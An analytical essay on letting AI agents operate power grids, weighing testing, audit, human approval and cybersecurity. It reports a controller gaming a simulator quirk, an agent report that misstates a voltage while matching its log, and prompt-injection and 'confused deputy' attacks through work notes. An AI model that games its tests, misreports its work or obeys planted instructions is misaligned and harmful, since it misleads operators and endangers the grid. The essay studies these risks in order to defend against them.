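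The proposal is only a design, and Zhang and colleagues present their list of failures as predictions still to be tested. They also argue that an agent is worth having only if it handles the whole cycle of work, because each part depends on the others. That seems too strong, since an agent that handled one kind of overload well could save an operator several minutes in an emergency. But a narrow authorization gives up some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive, because the utility has to decide in advance which problems the agent may solve and which limits it may relax. Some of the emergencies in which an agent would be most useful are ones the utility won't have anticipated.

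## Whether an AI agent can be tested, audited and corrected

However narrow the authorization, somebody has to judge whether the agent is good enough to receive it. Alrich thinks nobody can make that judgment about a language model. His main argument, in Energy Central, runs as follows:

1. People accept a risky technology if they can assess its risk before they use it, and if they trust the supplier to fix serious faults or at least warn about them.
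2. Nobody can assess a language model beforehand, because training produces a web of relationships between words that is too complex for a person to read.
3. For the same reason, nobody can trace a fault to its cause and remove it for good.
4. The grid needs 100 percent certainty that an agent will never, for example, invent an emergency and disconnect a line.
5. An AI agent should therefore never control a system that operates or monitors the bulk electric system.

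Alrich illustrates the first condition with email. A phishing message can let ransomware into a network, but companies keep using email because they can examine and strengthen their defenses. His example for the second condition is log4shell, a flaw in a component of a huge number of software products. Customers expected each developer to fix the flaw or tell them that it couldn't.

The email example partly undercuts the second premise. A company can't know which employee will click on a bad link, so it judges the risk from the defenses around its employees. It can also send fake phishing messages and count the clicks. A utility could assess an agent in both ways without examining the model's internals. Alrich also lists harm that AI has done, including a $250,000 payment to a fraudulent account and a fatal accident with a self-driving Uber in 2018. He got most of the list from Google's AI.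 The list shows that AI can fail badly, but a utility would also need to know how often it does.

### Whether the grid needs certainty

The conclusion depends heavily on the fourth premise, which contradicts how engineers plan the grid. The N-1 criterion covers the loss of any one important element but not every combination of losses. A small test grid with 46 lines and transformers has 46 × 45 ÷ 2 = 1,035 possible double outages, and a network with 10,000 has almost 50 million. Planners study some of these combinations and accept a small risk from the others.

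The electric power industry can't be certain how AI agents or human operators will act. Nobody can inspect an operator's brain to rule out a terrible decision next year, so a standard that required certainty would disqualify human operators too.

Alrich could still argue that operators at different companies mostly make their mistakes separately, while utilities that used the same model would share its faults. If ten control rooms ran one model and a heat wave exposed an error in it, all ten might take the wrong action within minutes. The N-1 criterion gives little protection against such simultaneous errors.

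*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper from operations research, also gives his view some support. They argue that average performance is a weak guide in high-stakes work because rare failures can account for most of the losses, so a system that is almost always safe isn't safe enough. They don't rule out letting AI act, but they argue that the more freedom a system has, the more explicit constraints and stress tests it needs.

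A weaker argument still holds even if certainty isn't required. A utility should show that an agent's failure rate is below a required limit before letting it act, and this may be very hard to show for a language model. The limit should depend on the action. A regulator might tolerate an occasional unnecessary shift of generation from one power plant to another, but hardly ever an unnecessary disconnection of customers.

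### How many clean trials it would take

If an agent has an unknown chance *p* of failing each trial, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

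| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

If the agent fails once, the utility needs about 474,000 trials instead of 300,000 to support the same bound of 1 in 100,000.

An agent that acted five times a day would take 164 years to complete 300,000 trials on the live grid, so the utility would have to use a simulator. Running the model in those trials could be inexpensive. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, ran 1,500 simulated sessions with three language models for $61. At that average price, 300,000 sessions would cost about $12,000.

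Making the trials independent and representative, as the formula requires, is much harder. In one part of Xia's experiment, the agents received 174 requests that would have broken a voltage limit, and no violation followed. Xia puts the upper bound on the violation rate at 2.1 percent, using a slightly stricter method than the one above. But the 174 requests came from only 29 grid situations, each presented to three models with two kinds of false data. If only the situations count as independent trials, the upper bound rises to about 10 percent. Running the same scenario a thousand times shows how consistent a model is, but provides very little evidence of how it would handle a different scenario.

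A random sample is even less informative about emergencies. If one situation in 1,000 is an emergency, a random sample of 300,000 contains about 300 of them. If the agent never fails in the sample, the upper bound on its failure rate in emergencies is 3/300, or 1 percent, even though the bound for all situations is 1 in 100,000. A utility can simulate more emergencies, but only the kinds that somebody has thought of. The companies surprised by the San Onofre scheme in 2011 would probably have left that case out of a test for an AI agent too.

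The evidence also goes out of date. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) lists updates to hosted models among the things that can change an agent's actions when the task stays the same. Strictly speaking, each new version resets the count of clean trials to zero. A utility can keep its count by freezing the model, as a configuration baseline would require anyway, but the grid will still change. Tests run before a large data center opens may be of little use in predicting how the agent will handle the same lines afterwards.

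### Tests on engineering studies

In most published tests of language models on power-system tasks, an agent analyzes a saved case and reports what it finds. An error in the report does not affect a real grid, and an engineer can check the report before anyone acts on it.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could find the 20 most dangerous of the 1,035 double outages on the small test grid mentioned above. Each agent could simulate only 80 of them. The researchers repeated the task under eight patterns of demand and production. GPT-5.5, the best of the four language models, found 30 percent of the worst 20 on average. A simple script that first checked the pairs of lines carrying the most power found 52 percent, and random choice found 8 percent. GPT-5.5 was better at finding a single very bad case. The worst outage it found was on average 96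 percent as severe as the true worst.

The agents in that test also had a tool for shifting production between plants to reduce the danger, but none of the language models used it. A script that did use it lowered the average severity of the worst cases by about 8 percent. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may do better, and the simulation left out voltage problems. Even so, a utility should compare any agent with the ordinary programs it could use instead, since the agent may perform worse than a simple ranking.

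Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues tested two more kinds of study, running each AI model ten times. In the first, the agent had to repair a faulty computer model of a solar plant by changing four of its settings, in at most five attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded all ten times, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 succeeded nine times. In the second, the agent had to pick out the three most dangerous of ten short circuits, simulate them and evaluate remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time, two Claude models nine times and Haiku seven times. A small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, never succeeded. Haiku and Qwen failed mainly because they had trouble operating the simulation software, not because they misjudged the danger.

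These are good results for an engineering assistant, but with ten successes in ten attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent. That figure applies only to the one case used in every attempt. The models' median times for the second task ranged from just under six minutes to almost 12. In the hypothetical example of the overloaded line, where the command must go out by minute 12, the slowest model would have had almost no time to spare.

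The newest of these tests, *AgentiGrid* (Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues, 2026), was led from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and used a synthetic grid with 10,000 connection points. Four language models received detailed requests, such as to add a large load at one point and then simulate a fault there. The agents issued exactly the right commands in all 120 sessions, and the results matched a human engineer's. The requests spelled out the steps, so the task involved little judgment. On tasks that require combining evidence from several places, *PowerBench* (2026) found that leading models do reasonably well when analyzing one device but struggle with several. Many of their failures came after they had retrieved the evidence they needed. Relieving an overload is one of these harder problems, because every remedy changes the flows on other lines.

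### Tests in which the AI acts

In *RestoreBench*, Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models simulated grids with so little voltage support that the simulation software could find no workable operating state. The agents could take up to ten steps, one at a time, to change generators' voltage settings, switch voltage-support equipment or adjust transformers. Agents that saw the result of each step generally did better than chatbots that had to commit to a whole sequence in advance.

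This is still an easier problem than an emergency in a control room. The researchers had confirmed that every case could be solved in ten steps or fewer, whereas a real operator may face a problem with no good solution. The simulated grid also did not change for up to 40 minutes while the agent worked, and an agent could succeed even if some voltages remained outside their normal range. The researchers ran each combination of model, design and case only once.

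In a closed-loop test, the simulated grid changes after every action, and the agent bases its next decision on the result. Most such tests use specialized controllers instead of language models. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that proposes actions by optimization, then simulates ten minutes ahead to choose among them. The controller kept a 118-point grid running to the end in 189 of 208 scenarios.

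Part of that success came from a quirk of the test. The simulator regularly attacked lines in each region, but it canceled an attack if one of the region's target lines was already out of service. The controller therefore kept selected lines disconnected to prevent attacks. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that this works only because of the simulator's rule. On a real grid, it would remove useful lines without preventing storms. If an agent learned such a trick during training, a utility might see only the excellent score.

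Two tests of controllers that learned from simulated experience also had mixed results. In *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), the controller kept a simulated grid running for an average of 93 percent of the maximum time, compared with 10.5 percent with no intervention. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) converted a neural network into simpler, interpretable controllers. These completed 59 of 100 three-week runs, while the original network completed 37. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a controller that auditors can read. But the simulator allowed temporary overloads, so a controller could score well even if it was sometimes unsafe.

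These completion rates are far below what a control room could accept, although the tests were much harsher than normal operation. In the 208-scenario test, the simulator scheduled an attack in each region about every 32 hours.

Xia's November 2026 experiment is closer to the case in dispute because language models made the decisions and the simulator carried them out. Three Claude models decided whether solar plants on a local distribution grid could increase their output without pushing the voltage too high. Some of the data were false, but the agents often checked the data against customers' meters without being told to, which explains the clean result on the 174 unsafe requests.

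The agents did worse when the utility's records listed a solar unit on the wrong phase. Depending on the model, up to 4 of 23 unsafe requests then ended in a violation. The meter records contained the same error, so checking the meters helped less. The agents were also cautious when nothing was wrong, and released only 68 to 76 percent of the extra solar output that would have been safe. The experiment is good evidence that current models can notice bad data, but each session involved only one decision on a local grid.

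### When several companies use AI

A test of one agent can also miss problems that appear only when several companies use AI. RAND, a US research organization, describes thousands of grid simulations in which researchers gradually increased the number of operators with AI. The grid performed well at first, but its performance began to decline once enough operators had AI. These operators chose from a much wider range of actions, and operators without AI struggled to understand their neighbors' unexpected moves.

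RAND does not say how large the decline is, so the finding is more useful as a warning than as an estimate. The mechanism is plausible because control rooms rely on knowing what their neighbors are doing. An agent at one utility might reroute power to relieve a line, and an operator at a neighboring utility might see the sudden change in flow and reverse part of it. Each action might look sensible on its own. A reliability coordinator could test several companies' agents together in one simulation, with human operators running the control rooms that have no agent.

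### What an auditor would need

Testing an agent before use doesn't show what it did on a particular day. A dispute over security software suggests what records an auditor might want. CIP-015-1, which FERC approved in June 2025, requires companies to monitor traffic inside the protected networks of their high- and medium-impact systems, with a deadline in October 2028. Utilities are considering AI for this work because there are too many alerts for people to review.

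Eric Swidey, whose company sells AI decision-making frameworks to regulated businesses, gives the example of a tool that reduces 10,000 daily events to 500 alerts. An auditor may later ask why it dismissed one of the other 9,500. By then the supplier might have retrained the model three times, and nobody could reconstruct the decision. Energy Central's opinion piece *CIP-015-1 Is Approved* makes a similar point and argues that "we trusted the AI" is no defense because the standard requires a documented process.

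Swidey is probably too confident that a company violates the standard if it lacks an explanation for each dismissal. The company might instead show that it tested the tool, chose its settings deliberately and had an analyst review a sample of the dismissed events. But he is right that a company should make its records at the time of the decision and protect them from later changes.

For an agent that shifted 200 megawatts to relieve the invented line, a useful record would include:

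- the measurements, alarms and messages the agent received, with their times
- the exact model version, its standing instructions and its settings
- every tool the agent used and the result it got back
- every command it sent, the account it used and how the equipment responded
- the limits on its actions at the time, and the name of anyone supervising it

With this record, an auditor could check whether the line was overloaded and whether the agent stayed within its authority. If the utility had also kept the old model weights, engineers could rerun the decision and change one input at a time. If the agent still shifted the 200 megawatts after they removed the overload from its data, then the overload did not cause the action, even if the agent had given it as the reason.

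A model's stated reasons are much weaker evidence. A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, so the explanation may not describe how it chose the action. A report can also mislead when every number in it is correct. In two of the 120 sessions that Tsybina and colleagues ran, the report gave the lowest voltage anywhere on the grid, 0.963 of the normal level, as the voltage at the place under study, which was 1.096. This made the drop caused by the new load look like 0.026 instead of 0.159. An automatic check found no error because each number matched the log.

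An agent's stated reasons are still useful as claims to check. If an agent writes that it rejected a plan because a simulation showed low voltage, the log should contain that simulation. Mylonas and colleagues apply this rule in their scoring, giving an agent credit for a dangerous outage only if it both reported the outage and checked it with the simulator. It makes sense to check people's stated reasons too, since people can also invent good reasons afterwards.

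Swidey and the Energy Central piece both recommend having a second AI system challenge each decision before it takes effect and keeping a record of the debate for the auditor. This could catch careless mistakes. But if both systems use the same wrong measurement, they may reach the same wrong answer, and the record could persuade the auditor that it was right.

The log also needs protection. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) uses a chain in which each entry includes a code calculated from the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. The chain can reveal edits to the record, but not measurements that were wrong when they were entered.

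### Whether anyone can fix a fault

Alrich's third premise is largely true of the model itself. A developer whose program had the log4shell flaw could replace the faulty component and be confident that the flaw was gone. The supplier of a language model can retrain it or add a safeguard, but Alrich points out that the problem may come back in a slightly different form.

A utility could measure whether a correction to an agent had worked. Suppose the agent once mistook a failed sensor for an overloaded line and shifted production unnecessarily. Engineers could create thousands of variations of that case, with different lines, sensors and loadings, and run them on the corrected model. If the model passed 3,000 independent variations without repeating the mistake, the upper bound on its rate of that mistake in such cases would be about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The correction could still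 fail, as retraining a human operator can.

Alrich's condition is also less strict than his conclusion, since he accepts suppliers that can't fix a risk as long as they warn their customers. He adds that a supplier can warn them only if it knows the source of the risk. That is a fair objection to a vague warning that the model sometimes makes mistakes. But if a supplier warned that the model confuses two kinds of alarm, a utility could suspend the agent or block the action that the mistake leads to, even if nobody knew why the model confused them.

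### Limits outside the model

A separate program that decides which of an agent's commands reach the equipment can greatly reduce what the utility has to prove about the model. A harmful command gets through only if the agent proposes it and the program misses it, so the chance of that is the product of two smaller chances:

chance of a harmful action = chance that the agent proposes one × share of harmful proposals that the program misses

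Suppose a regulator allows at most one harmful action in 100,000 decisions, and a program checks the agent's proposals and blocks harmful ones. If the program misses at most 1 in 1,000 harmful proposals, the agent can make such a proposal in 1 of every 100 decisions and still meet the target. By the 3/*n* rule, about 300 trials in which the agent proposed nothing harmful, and 3,000 in which the program blocked a harmful proposal every time, would support these two rates. Testing the target directly would take 300,000 trials instead of 3,300, although the confidence that both bounds hold together could be as low as 90 percent. Engineers can also read the program, so they don't have to rely on trials alone.

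The calculation works only if the 3,000 proposals resemble the agent's actual mistakes, and it can be wrong if the program and the test rely on the same data. Rafy tested a program that simulates each proposed command before releasing it. A random generator, not a language model, produced the proposals. The program blocked all 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials, but Rafy had used the program's own grid model to decide which commands were unsafe. When the real line ratings were 20 percent lower than the program assumed, it accepted 30 percent of the unsafe commands. At that rate, an agent that proposed a harmful action once in 100 decisions would cause harm in 3 of every 1,000 decisions, which is 300 times the regulator's target.

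Xia found an even larger effect. A program that relied on the same data as the agent approved 95 percent of unsafe requests when the data were false. A stricter program, which also used readings from customers' meters and tried a small step before the full change, approved about 3 percent. But it rejected 22 percent of safe requests when the data were accurate, though Xia had deliberately chosen requests close to the limit. In another experiment, Xia offered the agents the stricter program as a tool, and they used it in at least 93 percent of sessions. Requiring them to use it didn't reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining violations came from requests the program had wrongly approved.

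Some limits don't depend on measurements. A cap of 200 megawatts per command, for example, holds even if every sensor is wrong. The utility should also cap the total over a period of time, or the agent could reach 1,000 megawatts in five commands. A utility can also leave dangerous actions out of the agent's tools. The agents in *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (Etingov and Biswas, 2026) can use simulation software only through 21 approved functions. On a live system, a similar list could omit load shedding. Writing "never shed load" in the prompt would not give the same protection, because nothing forces a model to obey its prompt, as Dai and colleagues point out.

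A limit can block a bad command but can't supply one that the agent fails to send. In the test by Mylonas and colleagues, the language models that never tried to shift production would have passed any check on their actions. For the invented overload, the utility could have the software alert the operator if the agent hadn't acted by minute 5, which would leave the operator seven minutes to find a remedy and send the command. The utility would still have to test how often the agent stayed idle, and whether an operator who had been relying on it could take over in that time.

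## Whether requiring human approval makes operation safer

Many plans for AI in the control room leave the final decision to a person. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) calls human oversight crucial, and NERC's white paper from the same month would give the operator the final input. People who want agents to act alone can answer that human approval may add little safety. Some decisions come too fast for a person and involve too many interacting parts for logic that engineers write in advance. An operator who has accepted a hundred good recommendations may barely read the next one. Operators' own errors and delays have also contributed to large blackouts. If all this is right, a company could satisfy a rule on human approval by having someone click "accept", and the grid would be no safer than if the agent had acted alone, and could be less safe because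 the click takes time.

Investigators have studied the 2003 North American blackout and the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal closely enough to check the claim about speed.

### Ohio, 2003

In the blackout of August 14, 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, the utility whose lines failed first, had tens of minutes to act. One of its high-voltage lines tripped at 15:05, two more had tripped by 15:42, and the loss of the Sammis-Star line just before 16:06 started the uncontrolled cascade. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* says that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star tripped could have averted the blackout, but elsewhere says that it may already have been too late by 15:46.

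The operators didn't use the time because they didn't know anything was wrong. Their alarm software had stopped working shortly after 14:14, and FirstEnergy had no alarm to warn them of that failure. The IT staff received automatic pages about failing servers but didn't tell the control room. When a neighboring utility called at 14:32 about a line that had tripped and reclosed, the operators saw no sign of it on their screens and didn't pursue it. At 15:41, after several more calls, one of them still thought the trouble was probably on someone else's system.

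The Midwest ISO, FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, should have been able to warn FirstEnergy's operators. But an analyst there had switched off the timer that ran the state estimator while fixing a fault, and forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch. A second data error then kept the estimator out of regular service until two minutes before the cascade. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* lists factors this blackout shared with those of 1965 and 1996, including operators' inability to see what was happening and their poor training for emergencies.

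Supporters of autonomy are right about human error, and what happened at FirstEnergy is their strongest evidence in the record of either blackout. The company's computers kept collecting valid measurements, so an agent that read those instead of waiting for alarms might have noticed the first lost line. It could have told the operators, but they had already discounted warnings from other control rooms and might have discounted this one too. An agent that needed approval would have had to ask them to cut off 1,500 megawatts of customer demand while they thought the grid was healthy.

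The agent would also have used FirstEnergy's data. The company rated Sammis-Star at 1,310 megavolt-amperes (a unit close to the megawatt), while its neighbor and the reliability coordinators used an emergency rating of 1,076. A loading of 1,200 would have been an emergency under their rating but not under the one the agent used.

The remedy was also simple enough for fixed logic. An under-voltage load-shedding scheme disconnects customers automatically when the voltage falls below a set level. Before the Sammis-Star line tripped, the voltage at its Star end had dropped to 90.8 percent of normal. Investigators considered 95 percent the minimum for the area, so such a scheme would have had a clear signal to act. But FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding. NERC afterwards required it to be able to shed 1,500 megawatts within ten minutes of an order, by hand or automatically. An AI agent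 might have made up for the missing automation, but FirstEnergy had last made major updates to its control software in 1998 and might not have maintained an agent well either.

Fast automation also caused harm that day. Backup relays, which detect faults well beyond the end of their own line, registered heavy load as a fault on many key lines, as on Sammis-Star. The task force found that these relays made the cascade spread faster and left operators less time to contain it.

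### Spain and Portugal, 2025

On April 28, 2025, people were too slow to stop the rise in voltage that blacked out Spain and Portugal. Alternating current carries reactive power as well as the power that does useful work, and equipment can supply reactive power to raise the voltage or absorb it to lower the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the official findings, reports that voltages in Spain started to rise at 12:32:00. A transformer near Granada tripped at 12:32:57, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation, and larger losses followed 19 and 20 seconds later. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher and made more plants disconnect. By 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of the European grid.

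Shunt reactors absorb reactive power and could have helped hold the voltage down, but operators in Spain switched them by hand. About 58 percent of reactor capacity was in service at 12:32, according to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. The Spanish operators had no time to connect the remaining reactors.

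So the grid needed faster action, and fairly simple automation could have supplied some of it. The panel recommended switching the reactors automatically and having power plants respond to voltage, because many of Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less whenever they produced less. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, likewise found that the lack of automatic switching slowed the response. None of these measures requires AI, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the recommended solutions as ones that companies can already deploy.

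The reactors alone may not have been enough, since they adjust the voltage in steps and can't follow it continuously. The panel's simulations showed that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade, but power plants could also have provided those margins. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish transmission operator, maintained that enough plants were connected that day to control the voltage dynamically. The company has an interest in saying so, but the panel did find that some conventional plants hadn't given the support the rules required. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) adds that such shortfalls had occurred in Spain before, so someone could have acted on them well before April.

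Some fixed automation failed too. The schemes that automatically disconnect customers worked as designed, but engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation, not for runaway voltage. According to ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, the defense plans had functioned properly in July 2021, when the Iberian grid separated from the rest of the continent. This failure gives some support to the case for agents, since an agent might recognize an emergency that nobody had planned for. But a language model would have had 57 seconds to respond between the first rise in voltage and the loss of the Granada transformer, and the models in the short-circuit study described earlier typically needed several minutes.

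An agent would have had a better chance before 12:32. During the previous half hour, operators had damped two oscillations with measures that also raised the voltage. An agent that simulated those measures might have proposed connecting more reactors in advance. About ten minutes passed between the end of the second oscillation and the final voltage rise, long enough for a person to read and approve a proposal.

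### How approval becomes a habit

Neither blackout involved operators approving an AI's recommendations, so the claim about habit needs other evidence. NERC's white paper describes two problems. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Loss of situational awareness means that operators no longer have a clear picture of the grid because they rely on software to follow events. The paper warns that a human in the loop can exist "in name only".

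Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying close attention. People are also more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own. They get less practice at the task, so they become worse at spotting mistakes. An agent also produces reasoning, commands and changes of plan faster than anyone can review them.

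This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from programmers and chatbot users. In one study it cites, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. A system operator could similarly assume that a switching plan was correct because it had passed a simulation. However, operators train for emergencies, and a proposal to shift 200 megawatts between two plants is much quicker to check than a long computer program. The developers' habits are a reason to expect some automation bias in control rooms, but they don't indicate how much.

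Supporters of autonomy can use only part of this argument. Mitchell and colleagues want to improve oversight rather than reduce it, because they think testing can't find all of an agent's mistakes in advance. They recommend pauses at important points to make people think, training in the signs of fatigue, job rotation, and regular practice of the skills that an agent would otherwise take over.

Alrich regards an operator who blindly obeys an AI as a staffing problem, which is fair if the operator would carry out an obviously absurd recommendation. It is less convincing for a conscientious operator who has found the AI almost always right. Suppose an agent makes five recommendations a day and one in 1,000 is wrong. The control room will see a wrong one about every 200 days. If five operators share the work equally, each will see one about every 1,000 days. A replacement would see errors just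 as rarely and would probably develop the same habit of obeying the AI.

Alrich is right that the employer has to deal with it, though. A utility could insert wrong recommendations into simulator sessions and count how many the operators catch. If they caught 30 out of 60, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share they catch would be about 37 to 63 percent. The test might overstate how many they would catch on the job, because people in a simulator expect trouble.

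### When approval prevents more harm than it causes

Even an operator who catches many errors can make things worse by refusing good recommendations. In this invented example, four numbers describe how approval works:

- *p* is the share of the agent's recommendations that are wrong and would do harm.
- *c* is the share of those errors that the operator catches.
- *f* is the share of good recommendations that the operator wrongly refuses.
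- *h* is the chance that such a refusal does harm.

The expected harm per recommendation is *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*fh*. The first term comes from errors the operator misses, and the second from good actions the operator blocks. If the agent acts alone, the expected harm is *p*.

Suppose the agent errs in 0.1 percent of its recommendations (*p* = 0.001). The operator catches half of those errors (*c* = 0.5) but also refuses 1 percent of the good recommendations (*f* = 0.01), and each such refusal does 5 percent as much harm as an uncaught error (*h* = 0.05). With approval, the expected harm per recommendation is 0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 + 0.0004995, or about 0.001. That is about the same as with no human at all, because refusing good recommendations does almost as much harm as catching errors prevents.

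Approval reduces harm only when *pc* is greater than (1 − *p*)*fh*. The table changes one or two numbers at a time.

| Change from the starting case | Harmful outcomes per 100,000, agent alone | Harmful outcomes per 100,000, with approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| The agent errs ten times as often (*p* = 0.01) | 1,000 | 550 |
| The agent errs a tenth as often (*p* = 0.0001) | 10 | 55 |
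| Refusals rarely do harm (*h* = 0.001) | 100 | 51 |
| Refusals often do harm (*h* = 0.5) | 100 | 550 |
| The operator accepts nearly everything (*c* = 0.1, *f* = 0.001) | 100 | 95 |

Requiring approval is clearly worthwhile when the agent is mediocre, but when the agent is very good, the same operator does more harm than good. This is a problem for a rule that would require approval forever. In the last row, the operator approves out of habit and catches few errors but also blocks few good actions, so approval is nearly useless but not dangerous.

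*h* depends heavily on how much time is left. In the invented example of the overloaded line, where the deadline is minute 12, an operator who wrongly refuses the shift at minute 2 has ten minutes to find another remedy, while one who refuses at minute 11 has only one minute. In Ohio, *h* would have been close to 1 by the end.

The formula leaves out several things, most importantly that some harms are worse than others. If a wrong action did ten times as much damage as a harmful refusal, approval would be worthwhile in the starting case even if the operator caught only about 5 percent of the errors. This favors requiring approval for load shedding, where a mistake cuts off customers' power.

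Delay, by contrast, counts against requiring approval. If waiting for the operator caused harm in one of every 1,000 cases in which a good recommendation was eventually accepted, the starting figure with approval would rise from 100 to 199.

The four numbers also affect one another. People may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, so a better agent could lower *c*. If the agent and the operator rely on the same false measurement, *c* could be close to zero for the resulting errors. The formula also leaves out the possibility that an operator who refuses a recommendation will do something better than the agent proposed.

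### Supervision with an override

Human supervision avoids the wait and most of the wrong refusals, because the agent's action goes ahead unless someone stops it. But the operator has to notice an error after the agent has begun to act, and be able to undo it. Suppose the operator notices 30 percent of the errors and can reverse half of those before they do harm. Supervision then prevents 15 percent of the harm, so the starting figure falls from 100 to 85, or to slightly above 85 if the operator sometimes overrides a good action. That is a modest improvement over both approval and an unsupervised agent.

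Evidence from Ohio suggests that human operators can be poor monitors. When FirstEnergy's servers failed, the paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, but their pens drew flat lines. The task force found no indication that any operator noticed or reported this.

Taking over from an agent is even harder. Mitchell and colleagues discuss an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge identified in 1983, which is that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it matters most. An agent that handled every ordinary overload would leave operators with only the ones it couldn't solve. If it stopped trying to fix the overload in the invented example at minute 10, the operator would have two minutes to learn what it had already changed, find a remedy it had missed and send the command.

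Losing automation isn't always dangerous. FirstEnergy also lost its automatic generation control for two short periods that afternoon, with no apparent effect on the blackout. The alarm failure was far worse because the operators didn't know about it and kept relying on the alarms. A supervised agent would therefore need a separate program that alerts the control room, as well as the IT department, when the agent has stopped or is working from old data.

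Operators could keep in practice by handling some overloads themselves. If the control room had five overloads a day and the agent left one in five to the operators, they would handle about one a day. Most would be easy, so operators would have to practice the hard ones on a simulator.

Supervision is most useful for frequent actions that an operator can reverse, such as shifting small amounts of generation between power plants. For load shedding, which an override can't undo, approval is better when the operator has several minutes and reliable information. When the operator has only seconds or may not know that anything is wrong, a fixed scheme that engineers have already studied is easier to justify than either human approval or an agent's decision.

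## The cybersecurity risk of giving an AI agent control

The failure rates in the last two sections describe accidents and are a poor guide to what an attacker can do. The earlier target of one harmful action in 100,000 decisions depended on a small chance that the agent would propose something harmful and a small chance that a checking program would miss it. An attacker who could plant text that reliably misled the agent, and falsify the measurements the program relied on, would push both chances toward 1. A long run of trials without failures is little evidence that the system would withstand such an attack. A utility has to ask who could influence the agent and what the agent could then do.

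An AI that only advises operators is already worth attacking, because it may hold sensitive information and operators may act on its advice. Letting it act adds a path from its output to the equipment and a login that can send commands. It may also remove the person an attacker would otherwise have to fool. NERC's November 2024 white paper has a chapter on cybersecurity, but its broad category of active control does not separate systems that keep that person from systems that do not.

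### Five ways it could go wrong

| What goes wrong | What protects the equipment if the AI advises | What protects it if the AI acts |
|---|---|---|
| False measurements | The operator, who may see the same false data | Separate checks, if they use other data |
| Hostile instructions in text | The operator's judgment | The agent's permissions and separate checks |
| Stolen credentials | The login can't send commands | Limits on the agent's account |
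| A compromised supplier | The operator's judgment | Permissions, and checks the supplier doesn't control |
| Unauthorized action, no attacker | The lack of any connection to the controls | The agent's permissions and separate checks |

False measurements can cause control actions even when no AI is involved. NERC's *2025 Emerging Security Risks Survey Supplemental Information* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an attacker falsifies the time stamps on a transmission operator's measurements. The reliability coordinator's state estimator then miscalculates, and remedial action schemes operate when they shouldn't.

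How much an acting agent adds to this danger depends on what the attacker falsifies. A hidden overload does the same harm whether the AI acts or only advises, because the AI doesn't respond to it in either case. But if the line in the invented example is healthy and the attacker makes it look overloaded, an acting agent would shift 200 megawatts from plant A to plant B. Suppose half of plant B's extra output flows over a nearby line that has a normal rating of 900 megawatts and already carries 850. That line would then carry 950 megawatts, or about 106 percent of its rating. An operator who received the same shift as advice might compare another meter first. An agent might do so too, as the agents in Xia's experiment often did, but the utility would need a separate program to ensure that the comparison happens.

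Prompt injection is a newer problem. A language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text, so a sentence an attacker puts in a document can work as a command. Automatic generation control isn't exposed to this because its inputs are numbers, not text. An agent that reads maintenance tickets, emails or supplier notes is exposed through all of them, and an attacker can plant text there without a SCADA login. An operator may question an AI's advice to disconnect a healthy line, but if the AI can act on its own, the command goes out unless its permissions or a separate check block it.

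*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partners from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a related danger called the "confused deputy", in which someone with few permissions manipulates a program that has more. In one example, a person outside the privileged IT group asks an agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. On the grid, the person might be a technician who can file a work note but has no authority to switch a line. A utility could have one model read such notes and pass only a few fixed fields, such as a line number and a time, to the agent that controls the equipment. This would block most hidden instructions, but a false line number could still get through.

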